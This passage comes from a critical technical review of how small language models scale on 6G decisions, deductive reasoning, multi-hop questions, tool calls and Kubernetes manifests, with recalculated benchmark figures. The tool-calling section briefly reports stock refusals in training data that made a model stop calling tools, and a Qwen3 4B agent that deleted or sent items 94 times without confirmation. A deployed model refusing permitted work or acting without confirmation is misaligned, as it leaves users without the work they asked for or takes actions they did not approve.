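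The Liquid AI step also spans two model generations, so some of its gain may come from better training. In the Qwen family, the gain per doubling falls by more than half above 3B. The *6G-Bench* paper shows a similar slowdown in two more families. Llama went from 62.3% at 3B to 66.6% at 8B, or about 3 points per doubling. Ministral averaged 73% over the five groups at 3B, 78% at 8B and 79% at 14B, or 2 to 3 points per doubling.

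Llama is the only family whose score rises steeply with size, from 22.8% at 1B to 62.3% at 3B in the earlier run. With the 1B model's higher score from the later run, the gap is still about 25 points. Llama users therefore have good reason to avoid the 1B model for decisions like these, but Granite and Liquid AI models that are smaller or only slightly larger already score above 50%.

The data support three narrower findings. First, accuracy rises by roughly 8 points per doubling between 135M and 7B, with smaller gains above about 3B. Second, in the Granite and Liquid AI families, models start to answer more than half the questions correctly between 350M and about 1.2B to 1.5B. The study has no model between those sizes, so the rise there could be smooth or sudden. Third, the choice of model can matter more than its size. Granite and Llama at about 1B differ by 18.6 points, more than the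 gain from two doublings. In the earlier run, Ministral 3B beat Qwen2.5 7B in all five groups. Hunyuan-A13B scored only 51.4% despite having 80B total parameters, and it also did badly on Li's test of rare facts.

### The "instability gap" and random guessing

Ferrag and colleagues also randomly sampled several answers from each model. The difference between pass@5 and pass@1, which they call the instability gap, shrinks from 36.5 points at 135M parameters to 3.1 at 7B. They conclude that the smallest models may contain correct lines of reasoning that they do not reliably select when they answer only once.

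Random guessing produces a large gap. On a four-option question, one guess is right 25% of the time, and at least one of five guesses is right 76% of the time. That gap of 51 points is larger than that of any model in the study.

To correct for guessing, suppose a model always answers a share s of the questions correctly and guesses at random on the rest. Its pass@1 is then s + (1 − s)/4. It fails all five attempts on 0.75⁵ ≈ 0.237 of the questions it guesses on, so its pass@5 is 1 − (1 − s) × 0.237. For Granite 350M, a pass@1 of 37.2% gives s = 16% and an expected pass@5 of 80%. If a model's later attempts found correct answers more often than guessing would, its pass@5 would have to be higher than this expected value.

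| Model | pass@1 | pass@5 | Gap | pass@5 expected from knowing or guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guesser | 25.0% | 76.3% | 51.3 | 76% |
| SmolLM2 135M | 22.4% | 58.9% | 36.5 | 76% |
| Granite 4.0 350M | 37.2% | 75.5% | 38.3 | 80% |
| LFM2 350M | 35.8% | 71.4% | 35.6 | 80% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 37.3% | 72.9% | 35.6 | 80% |
| Granite 4.0 1B | 55.9% | 77.6% | 21.7 | 86% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 53.1% | 66.9% | 13.8 | 85% |
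| Qwen2.5 3B | 64.3% | 69.4% | 5.1 | 89% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 70.7% | 73.8% | 3.1 | 91% |

Every model scores below the expected value. Only Granite 1B has a higher pass@5 than a random guesser, by about a point. The two 350M models come close to the guesser, and SmolLM2 is far below it.

Another problem with the gap is that the two scores cover different questions. Pass@1 is the average over all 30 tasks, but the researchers measured pass@5 on only the seven they judged to need the most reasoning. On the same questions, pass@5 could fall below pass@1 only through sampling luck. Yet in the *6G-Bench* paper, Llama 3.2 1B has a pass@1 of 22.8% and a pass@5 of 20.6%, because the seven tasks were harder for it than the other 23. The paper also gives pass@1 for each of the seven tasks, which allows a fair comparison. On those tasks, Llama 3.2 3B averaged 62% with one attempt and 79% with five, still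 below the 88% expected if the model either knew each answer or guessed.

The prompt also leaves little room for hidden reasoning. It requires a single letter in a JSON object, and when Ferrag and colleagues measured speed, the models wrote only eight tokens per answer. With sampling turned off, a model gives the option with the highest probability. If the right answer appears only on the third attempt, the model usually gave another letter a higher probability.

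Larger models change their answers less from one attempt to the next, whether the answer is right or wrong. Qwen2.5 7B got 26% of the questions wrong five times in a row, compared with the 9% expected if it had guessed whenever it did not know. An operator may value this predictability, but asking a larger model again will seldom correct a mistake. More attempts with a small model produce more right answers, but so would random guesses, so any benefit would depend mostly on a program that can pick out the right one.

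Small models may still know more than their single answers show. A better test would let them write out their reasoning, sample many answers to each question and take the most frequent one. If that answer were right more often than a single answer to the same questions, the model would have had useful reasoning that did not show up in one attempt.

### The Edge Score

To compare models for use at the edge of the network, Ferrag and colleagues divide accuracy by the product of latency and memory:

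Edge Score = pass@1 / (latency in ms × peak memory in GB)

Each model's score is its pass@1 divided by the product of its time per query in milliseconds and its peak memory in gigabytes, multiplied by 10,000 for readability. LFM2 350M has a pass@1 of 0.358, takes 136.3 ms per query and has a listed peak memory of 0.137 GB, so it scores 0.358 / (136.3 × 0.137) × 10,000 = 192. Qwen2.5 7B scores 0.707 / (338.7 × 1.028) × 10,000 = 20. The smaller model therefore scores more than nine times higher, although it gets 64% of the decisions wrong and the larger one 29%.

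The listed memory figures don't match the models' sizes. At 16 bits, each parameter takes two bytes, so the 7.6B weights of Qwen2.5 7B alone need about 15 GB, but the study lists 1.03 GB. Granite 350M needs about 0.7 GB for its weights, but the study lists 16.2 GB. Perhaps the software spread some models over several of the server's eight graphics processors and the profiler read only one, though the paper describes single-processor runs. The last column of this table recalculates the score using only the memory that the weights need.

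| Model | pass@1 | Latency | Listed memory | Edge Score | Weights at 16 bits | Recalculated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2 350M | 35.8% | 136 ms | 0.14 GB | 192 | 0.7 GB | 37 |
| SmolLM2 135M | 22.4% | 50 ms | 0.33 GB | 134 | 0.3 GB | 165 |
| LFM2.5 1.2B | 53.0% | 153 ms | 0.27 GB | 131 | 2.3 GB | 15 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 53.1% | 210 ms | 0.45 GB | 56 | 3.1 GB | 8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 64.3% | 274 ms | 0.87 GB | 27 | 6.2 GB | 4 |
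| Qwen2.5 7B | 70.7% | 339 ms | 1.03 GB | 20 | 15.2 GB | 1.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 37.3% | 100 ms | 2.48 GB | 15 | 2.5 GB | 15 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 65.2% | 386 ms | 1.34 GB | 13 | 14.6 GB | 1.2 |
| Granite 4.0 350M | 37.2% | 1,815 ms | 16.2 GB | 0.1 | 0.7 GB | 3 |
| Granite 4.0 1B | 55.9% | 3,161 ms | 20.4 GB | 0.1 | 2.9 GB | 0.6 |

Recalculating the score with realistic memory figures puts SmolLM2 135M first, although it did worse than random guessing. It ranks second on the published score. Neither ranking supports the paper's advice to use models of 1.5B to 3B, because the two Qwen models in that range rank fourth and fifth on the published score and lower on the recalculated one.

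The Edge Score formula favours tiny models because accuracy varies much less than latency and memory use. The best of the ten models is about three times as accurate as the worst, but the product of published latency and memory varies by a factor of nearly 4,000. A script that always answered C would beat every model in the table because it would take almost no time or memory. Subtracting the 25% accuracy expected from guessing would help somewhat. On the published figures, SmolLM2's score would then be negative and LFM2.5 1.2B would lead. But a model could still make up for many wrong decisions with speed.

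The operator therefore has to set a minimum accuracy first and compare resource use only among the models that reach it. At a minimum of 50%, LFM2.5 1.2B has the highest Edge Score with either set of memory figures. At 60% it is Qwen2.5 3B, and at 70% only Qwen2.5 7B qualifies. None of the ten reaches 75%, although Ministral 8B scored 78% in the earlier run. Qwen2.5 1.5B is almost never the best choice, because LFM2.5 1.2B matches its accuracy with fewer resources. The advice to use 1.5B to 3B models suits only an operator who can accept 36% to 47% of decisions being wrong.

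Even a minimum of 70% is low for a model that works without supervision. If a mission involves ten independent decisions like these, Qwen2.5 7B gets all ten right about 3% of the time. The best model in the *6G-Bench* paper, Llama 4 Maverick at 82.9%, would do so 15% of the time. Ferrag and colleagues therefore recommend combining the models with rule-based safeguards and separate programs that verify each decision.

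Latency may need its own limit. *Bridging the Semantic Gap in 6G* (Mathur, Mathur and Pandya, 2026), a review of tiny models for 6G, allows a model 10 to 50 ms inside a broadband slice and less than 1 ms inside a low-latency one. The fastest model in the scaling study averaged 50 ms on a data-centre processor, and its times varied widely between queries. The *6G-Bench* paper reports much longer times on the same type of processor, 4.3 seconds per question for Llama 3.2 1B and 14.9 seconds for Qwen2.5 7B. Models like these could advise on which slice to use, but they are too slow to handle traffic inside a low-latency slice.

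## Deductive rules and multi-step questions: the claimed threshold at 1.6B parameters

The models in the 6G study only had to name one of four options. Hsiao and Dutta (2025), in *Unveiling Reasoning Thresholds in Language Models*, asked models to write out their reasoning before answering, and reported that this ability improves sharply at about 1.6B parameters. They tested 23 models from six families, ranging from 117M to 9B parameters. The models that define the threshold differ in age, training data and prompt as well as size, and other families show no break at the same point.

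### Commonsense questions and six rules of deduction

The first test was CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five options each. One asks what people use to absorb extra ink from a fountain pen (a blotter). For each of 1,221 new questions, the prompt began with seven solved questions, each with a sentence or two of reasoning before the answer, and the model answered in the same way. Researchers call this chain-of-thought prompting.

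The second test, PrOntoQA-OOD, covers six rules of deduction with 100 questions each. The model must write a proof from premises that a program generates with invented nouns, so knowledge of the world doesn't help. Four of the rules need only two or three sentences. For example, from "Every impus is loud" and "Alex is an impus" it follows that Alex is loud. The two harder rules require the model to assume something temporarily and work out what follows.

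Proof by cases starts from an either-or statement. Suppose every impus is a tumpus, every wumpus is a tumpus, and Alex is an impus or a wumpus. Alex is a tumpus in both cases, so Alex must be a tumpus.

A proof by contradiction starts by assuming the opposite of the claim. Suppose everything that is an impus or a wumpus is a tumpus, and Alex is not a tumpus. If Alex were an impus, Alex would be a tumpus, which contradicts the premise, so Alex is not an impus. The same argument shows that Alex is not a wumpus.

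Hsiao and Dutta base the threshold on three pairs of models:

| Test | Model below the gap | Model above the gap |
|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | GPT-2 XL, 1.5B: 19.6% | Stable LM 2, 1.6B: 43.0% |
| Proof by cases | GPT-2 Large, 774M: 0% | OpenELM Instruct, 1.1B: 53% |
| Proof by contradiction | GPT-2 XL, 1.5B: 0% | Stable LM 2 Zephyr, 1.6B: 22% |

On three of the short rules, every model scored above 95%. On the rule in the impus example, SmolLM2 135M scored 68% and the 270M OpenELM Instruct model scored 78%. Hsiao and Dutta also list this as a gap, but a 10-point difference on 100 questions could easily be chance. On CommonsenseQA, they found that models above 1.6B did much better than those below 1.5B, except in Apple's OpenELM family.

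### What else changes between 1.5B and 1.6B

The model below each gap is a GPT-2 model, from a family that OpenAI released in 2019 and trained on 40 GB of web text. Stability AI released Stable LM 2 in 2024, after training it on several far larger web collections along with books, code and mathematics. GPT-2 XL has 1.54B parameters and Stable LM 2 has 1.64B, or 7% more. By the scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues, that increase should lower the loss by only about 0.5%, yet the score on CommonsenseQA rises by 23 points.

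Hsiao and Dutta also used different prompts in the deduction test, giving the GPT-2 models three worked examples per question and all the others eight. GPT-2 can read at most 1,024 tokens, too few for eight worked proofs by contradiction. A GPT-2 score of zero may therefore partly reflect the smaller number of examples.

Small models from other families do not fail as the thresholds imply. OpenELM 270M solved 41% of the proofs by cases and SmolLM2 135M solved 19%, though both are far smaller than the supposed minimum of 774M to 1.1B. Among the instruction-tuned OpenELM models, the score on these proofs rose from 30% at 270M to 53% at 1.1B, about 11 points per doubling of size. On proof by contradiction, OpenELM 270M Instruct got 11% and Stable LM 2 Zephyr, which is six times larger, got 22%, a lead of only about two standard errors on 100 questions.

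Only two of the six families, OpenELM and SmolLM2, have models on both sides of 1.6B. OpenELM is the exception on CommonsenseQA. SmolLM2 has no model between 360M and 1.7B, so a jump in its scores could occur anywhere in that nearly fivefold range.

The scoring on CommonsenseQA also adds noise. A program looked for the phrase "So the answer is" followed by a letter, and marked replies without it as wrong. With five options, random guessing scores 20%, so GPT-2 XL was at chance. The smallest GPT-2 scored only 4.2%, probably because most of its replies contained no readable letter. Hsiao and Dutta treat unreadable replies as a weakness of models below the threshold, but Stable LM 2, the model just above it, gave more than 200 of them. It got at least 51% of its readable answers right, compared with 43% overall.

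Hsiao and Dutta set the repetition penalty to 0.0001 to stop models from returning empty text, and this setting probably affected every score. In the Hugging Face library they used, a value of 1 is neutral and lower values favour tokens that have already appeared, including those in the prompt. A value this low practically confines a model to the vocabulary of its prompt. That suits a proof, which reuses the words of its premises, but few people would run a model this way, and the setting may help some model families more than others.

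### Teaching the rules to models of 355M or less

Hsiao and Dutta then fine-tuned six of the smallest models, all with 355M parameters or fewer, on 1,620 worked examples covering all six rules. Afterwards every one of the six scored above 90% on the four short rules without any examples in the prompt. On the two long rules, the results were erratic. This table gives the scores before fine-tuning, with examples in the prompt, and after it, with none:

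| Model | Cases, before | Cases, after | Contradiction, before | Contradiction, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 135M | 19% | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| SmolLM2 135M Instruct | 13% | 0% | 3% | 42% |
| OpenELM 270M | 41% | 66% | 3% | 46% |
| OpenELM 270M Instruct | 30% | 4% | 11% | 12% |

The two GPT-2 models stayed at 0% on proof by cases.

After fine-tuning, OpenELM 270M beat the larger models above the two gaps, scoring 66% against 53% on proof by cases and 46% against 22% on proof by contradiction. So 270M parameters are enough to produce these proofs about half the time. But the test questions came from the same generator as the training examples, so the model may have learned a template for each proof rather than a general method.

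Proof length probably explains much of the difference between the rules, because a longer proof has more steps that all have to be right. The reference proofs have two or three sentences for the short rules, seven for proof by cases and 13 for proof by contradiction. The two long rules are also the only ones that require a temporary assumption, which adds difficulty, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. Hsiao and Dutta also cut the training text into blocks of 1,024 tokens, which may have split some of the long proofs.

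Length does not explain why SmolLM2 135M fell from 19% to 0% on proof by cases, or why its Instruct version learned proof by contradiction but lost proof by cases. Each model was trained only once, so some of this is probably luck. Zhao and colleagues found that some copies of a model succeeded and others failed when only the random seed differed.

### Six sizes of one family: the ThinkSLM benchmark

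A better test of the 1.6B threshold is to run several sizes of one family on the same questions. Srivastava, Cao and Wang (2025), in *Towards Reasoning Ability of Small Language Models*, tested 72 models, including compressed versions, on 14 benchmarks and repeated each experiment three times. The conference version, *ThinkSLM* (2025), covers 17. One of the benchmarks is CommonsenseQA, and another is GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems. These are the average scores of two families, in percent:

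| Model | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 46.9 | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 71.9 | 70.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 76.3 | 84.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 82.7 | 91.8 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 84.1 | 94.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 48.4 | 36.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 69.7 | 73.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.3 | 83.5 |

Qwen2.5 0.5B has less than a third of Stable LM 2's parameters but scored higher on CommonsenseQA than Stable LM 2 did in Hsiao and Dutta's test. The two studies used different prompts and scoring, so the comparison is loose. Qwen's score rises by 25 points from 0.5B to 1.5B and by only 4 from 1.5B to 3B, so most of its gain comes before 1.6B. Llama gains 21 points between 1B and 3B, a range that includes 1.6B. Both families improve quickly at small sizes and slowly afterwards, but Qwen slows down at a smaller size.

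How a model is trained matters at least as much as its size. Mistral 7B scored 54.8% on GSM8K, while Qwen2.5 7B scored 91.8%. Srivastava and colleagues attribute the gap to Qwen's training on 18 trillion tokens and its later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and conclude that sudden gains depend on the model family.

They also checked how much the scoring method changes a result. On 100 CommonsenseQA questions, human graders marked 62 of SmolLM2 1.7B's answers correct, while a program that searched for a fixed answer format found only 9. Much of a small model's apparent failure can therefore come from formatting, so they used GPT-4 models as judges. The judges agreed with the humans at least 97% of the time on that test, but sometimes marked nonsense as correct.

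For the sorting tests, they needed no judge. The model had to put randomly generated numbers in order and got credit only for a completely correct list. This is the clearest evidence in the study of how the length of a task moves the size a model needs:

| Numbers to sort | Qwen 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 14B | Llama 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, positive | 12% | 66% | 78% | 94% | 96% | 45% | 97% | 86% |
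| 16, positive | 0% | 34% | 48% | 70% | 84% | 1% | 73% | 75% |
| 32, positive | 0% | 1% | 3% | 39% | 61% | 0% | 17% | 60% |
| 32, positive and negative | 0% | 0% | 1% | 6% | 39% | 0% | 0% | 5% |

When sorting lists, the Qwen models pass 50% between 0.5B and 1.5B on eight numbers, between 3B and 7B on 16, and between 7B and 14B on 32. Llama passes 50% at smaller sizes on the longer lists, between 1B and 3B on 16 numbers and between 3B and 8B on 32, though it is behind Qwen on maths problems. Each family therefore has a threshold, but it varies with the length of the task and between families.

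A model can solve problems well and still be poor at checking solutions. On a test of finding and explaining errors in worked GSM8K solutions, Qwen2.5 3B scored 11 out of 100, Llama 3.1 8B scored 24 and Qwen2.5 32B scored 56. The 3B model solves 85% of GSM8K problems, but its low score on this test suggests it would be a poor choice for reviewing another small model's work.

### Questions that join several facts

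Multi-step questions can also require a model to combine facts from different places. Steele and Katz (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models*, gave models fictional documents and 50 attempts to guess a password-like string. In the control questions, the parts of the string appeared together. In the multi-hop questions, a model had to find, say, a relative's name in one place and the birth year in another, and join them. They ran each model alone and also as a team of three agents, which extracted facts, proposed patterns and produced guesses. Each figure in this table covers 15 multi-hop questions:

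| Model | Total parameters | Alone | Team of three agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 8B | 33% | 80% |
| Llama 2 13B | 13B | 7% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-V2 16B | 16B (2.4B active) | 0% | 27% |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 47B (12B active) | 40% | 53% |

Llama 3 8B beat the older Llama 2 13B by 12 successes to 3 in the team setting, a gap that would arise by chance only about three times in 1,000. Llama 2 13B found 82% of the relevant names and dates in the documents, so its main difficulty was combining them. Other differences are much less certain. Mixtral succeeded 8 times with teamwork and 6 times without it, which could easily be chance, although Steele and Katz report the gain as statistically significant. Their main text gives 120 trials in total, but their appendix gives 300.

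They also suggest a threshold of about 50B active parameters for multi-hop reasoning, which they call highly speculative. They fitted an S-curve with four adjustable constants to their results at 8B, 12B and 13B active parameters and one 70B result from other researchers. Such a curve can fit almost any four points. They also made an error in converting logarithms to parameters, because their 95% interval of 23.1 to 25.4 on a natural log scale corresponds to 11B to 107B parameters, not the 42B to 58B they state.

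A more useful finding is that Llama 3 8B alone did worse when it had to join more facts. It solved 80% of two-step questions and no four-step questions, while the team of agents stayed between 60% and 100%. Each figure is probably based on only five questions, but the pattern matches the sorting results.

Small models can answer such questions only if they write the steps down. In a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, written without Li, Allen-Zhu tested a question that needs two lookups. The text gives three people's birth years and says which other people were born in the same years, and the model must directly give the birth year of one of those other people. Models below 8B stayed near random guessing, at 33%. An advantage over guessing began to appear only at 8B parameters and 1 trillion training tokens, and it mostly vanished when the prompt included 500 tokens of unrelated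 text. Asking first who shares the person's birth year would turn the question into two easy lookups.

A model that doesn't write out its reasoning has to perform every step inside its layers. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025), GPT-2-style models needed more layers for each extra step. A 12-layer model learned two-step questions from the basic amount of training data, but needed 5 times as much for three steps and 20 times as much for four, and making the model larger did not eliminate this growth. Training data matter as much as parameter count for this kind of reasoning. In *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning* (2025), small models trained on networks of linked facts eventually matched larger ones, and the smallest sufficient model size grew with the complexity of the network of facts.

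### Models trained to reason at length

Developers have since used reinforcement learning to train small models to write long chains of reasoning, often thousands of tokens, before they answer. To find out how many steps such models can follow, Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues (2025), in *CogniLoad*, wrote puzzles about people whose attributes keep changing. A typical statement is that everyone wearing green socks now listens to electronic music, and after 20 to 250 of these statements the model must say, for example, what colour socks Brent is wearing. From 14,000 puzzles per model, they estimated the number of statements at which accuracy falls to 50% at average difficulty:

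| Model | Statements at 50% accuracy |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 31 |
| Qwen3 32B | 54 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 54 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning (3.8B) | 1 |
| Phi-4-reasoning (14B) | 52 |

Values below 20 statements are extrapolations, because no puzzle had fewer than 20. Still, a model just above 1.6B does not reach 50% on puzzles like these, even after training in long reasoning. The training recipe changes the limit about tenfold at nearly the same size, from 3 statements for the distilled 7B model to 31 for Qwen3 8B. Phi-4-reasoning, at 14B, does about as well as both 32B models.

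Qwen3 models can answer with or without long reasoning, so researchers can measure what it adds at each size. Zang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *A Syllogistic Probe*, did so with syllogisms, arguments with two premises and a conclusion. They tested 24 forms. Traditional logic accepts all of them, but modern logic rejects nine, because "All unicorns are hairy" does not imply that any unicorn exists. By modern rules, a model that accepts every argument scores 62.5%. These are the scores on English questions about things that do not exist:

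| Qwen3 size | Direct answer | After long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 62.5% | 61.8% |
| 1.7B | 47.6% | 70.3% |
| 4B | 61.7% | 77.6% |
| 8B | 64.6% | 97.2% |
| 14B | 68.1% | 84.5% |
| 32B | 68.5% | 82.1% |

Long reasoning did not help the 0.6B model, which accepted nearly everything, and it helped the 8B model most. The 8B model also beat the 14B and 32B models, so the results do not show a simple threshold. Part of the score depends on which convention a model follows, and a model that consistently applies traditional logic is not reasoning badly. Zang and colleagues found that distillation from DeepSeek-R1 alone did not produce the same change in an 8B Llama model.

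Long reasoning can also make a small model worse. In *SWE-QA* (2026), a test whose questions require linking several parts of a program's code, the reasoning version of Qwen3 4B scored 7.6 points lower than the ordinary version. Accuracy across the 15 models tested collapsed below 2B parameters, which suggested a minimum of about 3B for such questions. This is roughly double the 1.6B that Hsiao and Dutta proposed for a different task and set of models.

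When reasoning helps, larger models still make the same kinds of mistakes as smaller ones. *ARBOR* (2026) sorted the errors in the written reasoning of Qwen3 1.7B, 8B and 32B on the same questions into ten types, and every type occurred at every size. Between 1.7B and 8B, five types became rarer per step, while one, abandoning a subgoal, became more frequent. Only one of those five, continuing to work on an option the model had already ruled out, became rarer again between 8B and 32B.

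## Tool calls, configuration files and fault diagnosis

The 6G questions were multiple choice, but a model in a running system usually has to write text that another program acts on, so both its format and its content must be correct. Three studies from 2026 cover such tasks, which are, in rising order of difficulty, calling tools, writing configuration files and diagnosing faults. Some models of about 1.5B parameters produce the right format most of the time, especially with strict instructions, extra training or a filter on their output. Diagnosing faults is much harder. When researchers trained Qwen3 models to find the causes of faults in cloud software, those below 4B stayed well behind the larger ones, although a trained 1.5B Qwen2.5 model did well on an easier diagnostic task.

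### Tool calls from models under 2B

A tool call names a program and gives its inputs, usually in JSON. To work out 12 + 18/3 with a calculator, a model might write:

```
{"tool": "calculate", "parameters": {"expression": "12+18/3"}}
```

The software around the model reads this line, runs the calculator and adds the result to the prompt. In *Beyond Fluent Generation*, Shahriar and Mastoi (2026) tested five models with fewer than 2B parameters on such calls, running them on a CPU instead of a graphics card. They wrote 100 prompts, 20 for each of five tools: weather, web search, calculator, email and to-do list. Each prompt names the tool and lists every value, so the model only has to copy the name and values into the right format. Each model answered every prompt twice, once without random sampling and once with it.

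A program then removed any text around the JSON and checked the call in stages. The table gives the percentage of prompts that passed each stage and all earlier ones:

| Model | Sampling | Readable JSON | Right tool | All arguments present | Right values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | no | 82 | 75 | 72 | 72 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | yes | 54 | 42 | 35 | 32 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | no | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
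| Qwen2.5 1.5B | yes | 83 | 82 | 79 | 79 |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | yes | 8 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Pythia 1.4B | yes | 9 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Phi-1.5 (1.4B) | yes | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without sampling, the last three models scored zero at every stage.

Across all the runs, 658 calls failed, 588 of them (89%) because the program could not find readable JSON. The results also depended heavily on the clean-up step, since only 5 of the 1,000 complete replies were valid JSON without it.

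Within the Qwen family, size mainly affected the content of the calls. When the 1.5B model produced readable JSON, the call was correct 100% of the time without sampling and 95% with it. For the 0.5B model, the figures were 88% and 59%.

The results give little evidence about the effect of size across model families. The three other models are more than twice as large as Qwen2.5 0.5B and scored far lower. Shahriar and Mastoi warn that the results do not support a parameter threshold, and that the five models also differ in training, tokenizer and how well the prompt suits them. TinyLlama, for example, was trained to chat using special markup that the prompts left out.

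The clean-up program may have widened the gap. It took everything from the first opening brace to the last closing brace, so a model that wrote a correct call and then a second one would fail. Some failed replies did contain repeated objects.

The 20 prompts for each tool follow one template, so a model can fail many of them for the same reason. Without sampling, Qwen2.5 1.5B got every calculator, to-do and email call right but every weather call wrong. All 20 weather failures came from the same formatting error, which lowered its score by 20 points. With sampling, it got 70% of the weather calls right.

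Both Qwen models were slow on the CPU. In a separate test without quantisation, replies of up to 50 tokens took an average of 10.6 seconds with the 0.5B model and 30.8 seconds with the 1.5B model.

### What a format filter repairs

Constrained decoding prevents format errors. At each step, the software blocks every token that would break the required format, so the model can only produce a valid reply. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, tested five models of 0.6B to 4B on 14 tasks, such as extracting the prices from a receipt or calling a function. With the filter, every reply from every model had a valid format. The other scores, in percent, were:

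| Model | Valid format, no filter | Right content, no filter | Right content, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 93 | 87 | 94 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 79 | 77 | 99 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 79 | 78 | 99 |
| Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | 93 | 93 | 100 |
| Qwen3 4B | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Chavan concludes that a gap in content remains and depends on size, but the gap at 0.6B comes entirely from one task, which required a web search and then an email. The model only ever made the search call and scored 0.2 out of 1. Spread over 14 tasks, the missing 0.8 accounts for the whole shortfall of 5.7 percentage points. Llama 1B made both calls and got full marks, but the text of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." These 14 fairly easy tasks therefore cannot show how the content of calls improves with size.

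Filtering also improves the format of larger models' tool calls more than their correctness. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a filter raised Qwen3 8B's share of validly formatted calls by 15.5 percentage points on the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a standard test of tool use, but its share of correct calls by only 5.5 points. The Llama and Mistral models tested already produced valid calls every time and gained nothing.

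### Knowing when not to call

Every prompt in Shahriar and Mastoi's test needed a tool call. Real users also make requests that none of the available tools can handle, and the model should then decline to call one. In *AuditKIT* (2026), Qwen2.5 7B correctly answered 98% of the questions that needed one simple call, but only 59% of those where it should not have called a tool. The 14B model declined more often, though there were 100 questions of each kind, so the difference could be due to chance.

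Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, compared three sizes of Qwen3 on 200 user requests. Each request appeared once with ten tools that included the right one and once with ten that did not. A filter allowed only the ten tool names or "None". The scores in English, in percent, were:

| | Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the right tool when there is one | 43.0 | 45.0 | 72.5 |
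| Declines when there is none | 35.5 | 50.5 | 48.2 |

Models picked the right tool much more often at 4B than at 1.7B, but they did not get better at declining to call one. Lee presents these scores only as context for comparing filters. That caution is justified because the right tool always came first in the list, so a model that preferred the first option would have scored well on tool choice.

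The filter changed how often the models declined. When Qwen3 0.6B could write one line freely, it declined correctly 59% of the time but picked the right tool only 16.5% of the time. With the filter, it named tools more often, both when it should have and when it should not have. In the worst case, adding the filter to a model that could otherwise write at length lowered its accuracy in declining by 29.5 points.

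Larger models are no better at rejecting a wrong tool that looks plausible. In *Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave models a tool whose inputs fitted the request but whose purpose did not. For example, a user might ask whether a game is on sale for PlayStation when the only tool checks prices for Nintendo Switch. Qwen3 models called the irrelevant tool in 60% of cases at 4B, 53% at 8B, 60% at 14B and 62% at 32B. Fine-tuning the 8B model on similar cases cut its rate from 52% to 2.5%. Learning to decline therefore seems to depend much more on training examples than on size, at least between 4B and 32B.

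Poor training examples can make a small model worse at calling tools. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, found that widely used public training data contain many stock refusals. When they fine-tuned a small model on these data, it largely stopped calling tools, and its score on part of the Berkeley leaderboard fell from 88.0 to 31.4. Filtering out the refusals brought the score back up to 84.8.

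Kovalenko and Redchych also trained models to consider what a call does, for example to ask the user before deleting an event or sending an email. Before this training, Qwen3 4B completed 53% of the tasks in a simulated office and deleted or sent something without confirmation 94 times. Afterwards it completed 99% of the tasks of the kind it had trained on. On a harder set with new kinds of task, its completion rate rose from 52% to 81%. With unfamiliar tools, it often failed to ask for confirmation.

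### Writing Kubernetes files

A configuration file is longer than a tool call, and its parts have to agree with one another. Kubernetes is software that runs applications across many computers. An operator describes the desired state in a text file called a manifest, and Kubernetes starts and connects programs until the system matches it. This manifest runs two copies of a web server and gives them a shared network address:

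```yaml
apiVersion: apps/v1
kind: Deployment
metadata:
  name: shop
spec:
  replicas: 2
  selector:
    matchLabels:
      app: shop
  template:
    metadata:
      labels:
        app: shop
    spec:
      containers:
        - name: web
          image: nginx:1.27
---
apiVersion: v1
kind: Service
metadata:
  name: shop
spec:
  selector:
    app: shop
  ports:
    - port: 80
```

The `replicas` line sets the number of copies. The second part, the Service, finds the copies by their label, `app: shop`, and sends them traffic.

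Kozachok, Bakaev and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Instrumental Data Distillation for Kubernetes Manifest Generation*, trained a 1.5B model to write such files and checked each one at four levels:

1. Syntax: the text must be valid YAML, the indented format shown above. A wrong indent fails, and so does a sentence of explanation before the file.
2. Schema: every field must exist in Kubernetes 1.30, be in the right place and hold the right type of value. The line `replicas: two` would fail, because the field takes a number.
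3. Links between parts: for example, the Service's label must match the label on the programs. With `app: store` in the Service, the file would pass the first two levels, but no traffic would reach the web servers.
4. Security: two scanners look for dangerous settings. Only a short list of critical problems makes a file fail.

The researchers had a much larger model, DeepSeek-V4 Flash, write manifests on request and kept only those that passed all four levels as training data. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B with the low-rank method on a laptop, without using a graphics card. The best run took about five hours. The test set had 200 requests.

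| Training examples | Prompt | Output limit | Files that passed all four levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | ordinary | 512 tokens | 82.0% |
| 2,000 | ordinary | 512 tokens | 78.5% |
| 1,000 | strict | 768 tokens | 91.0% |
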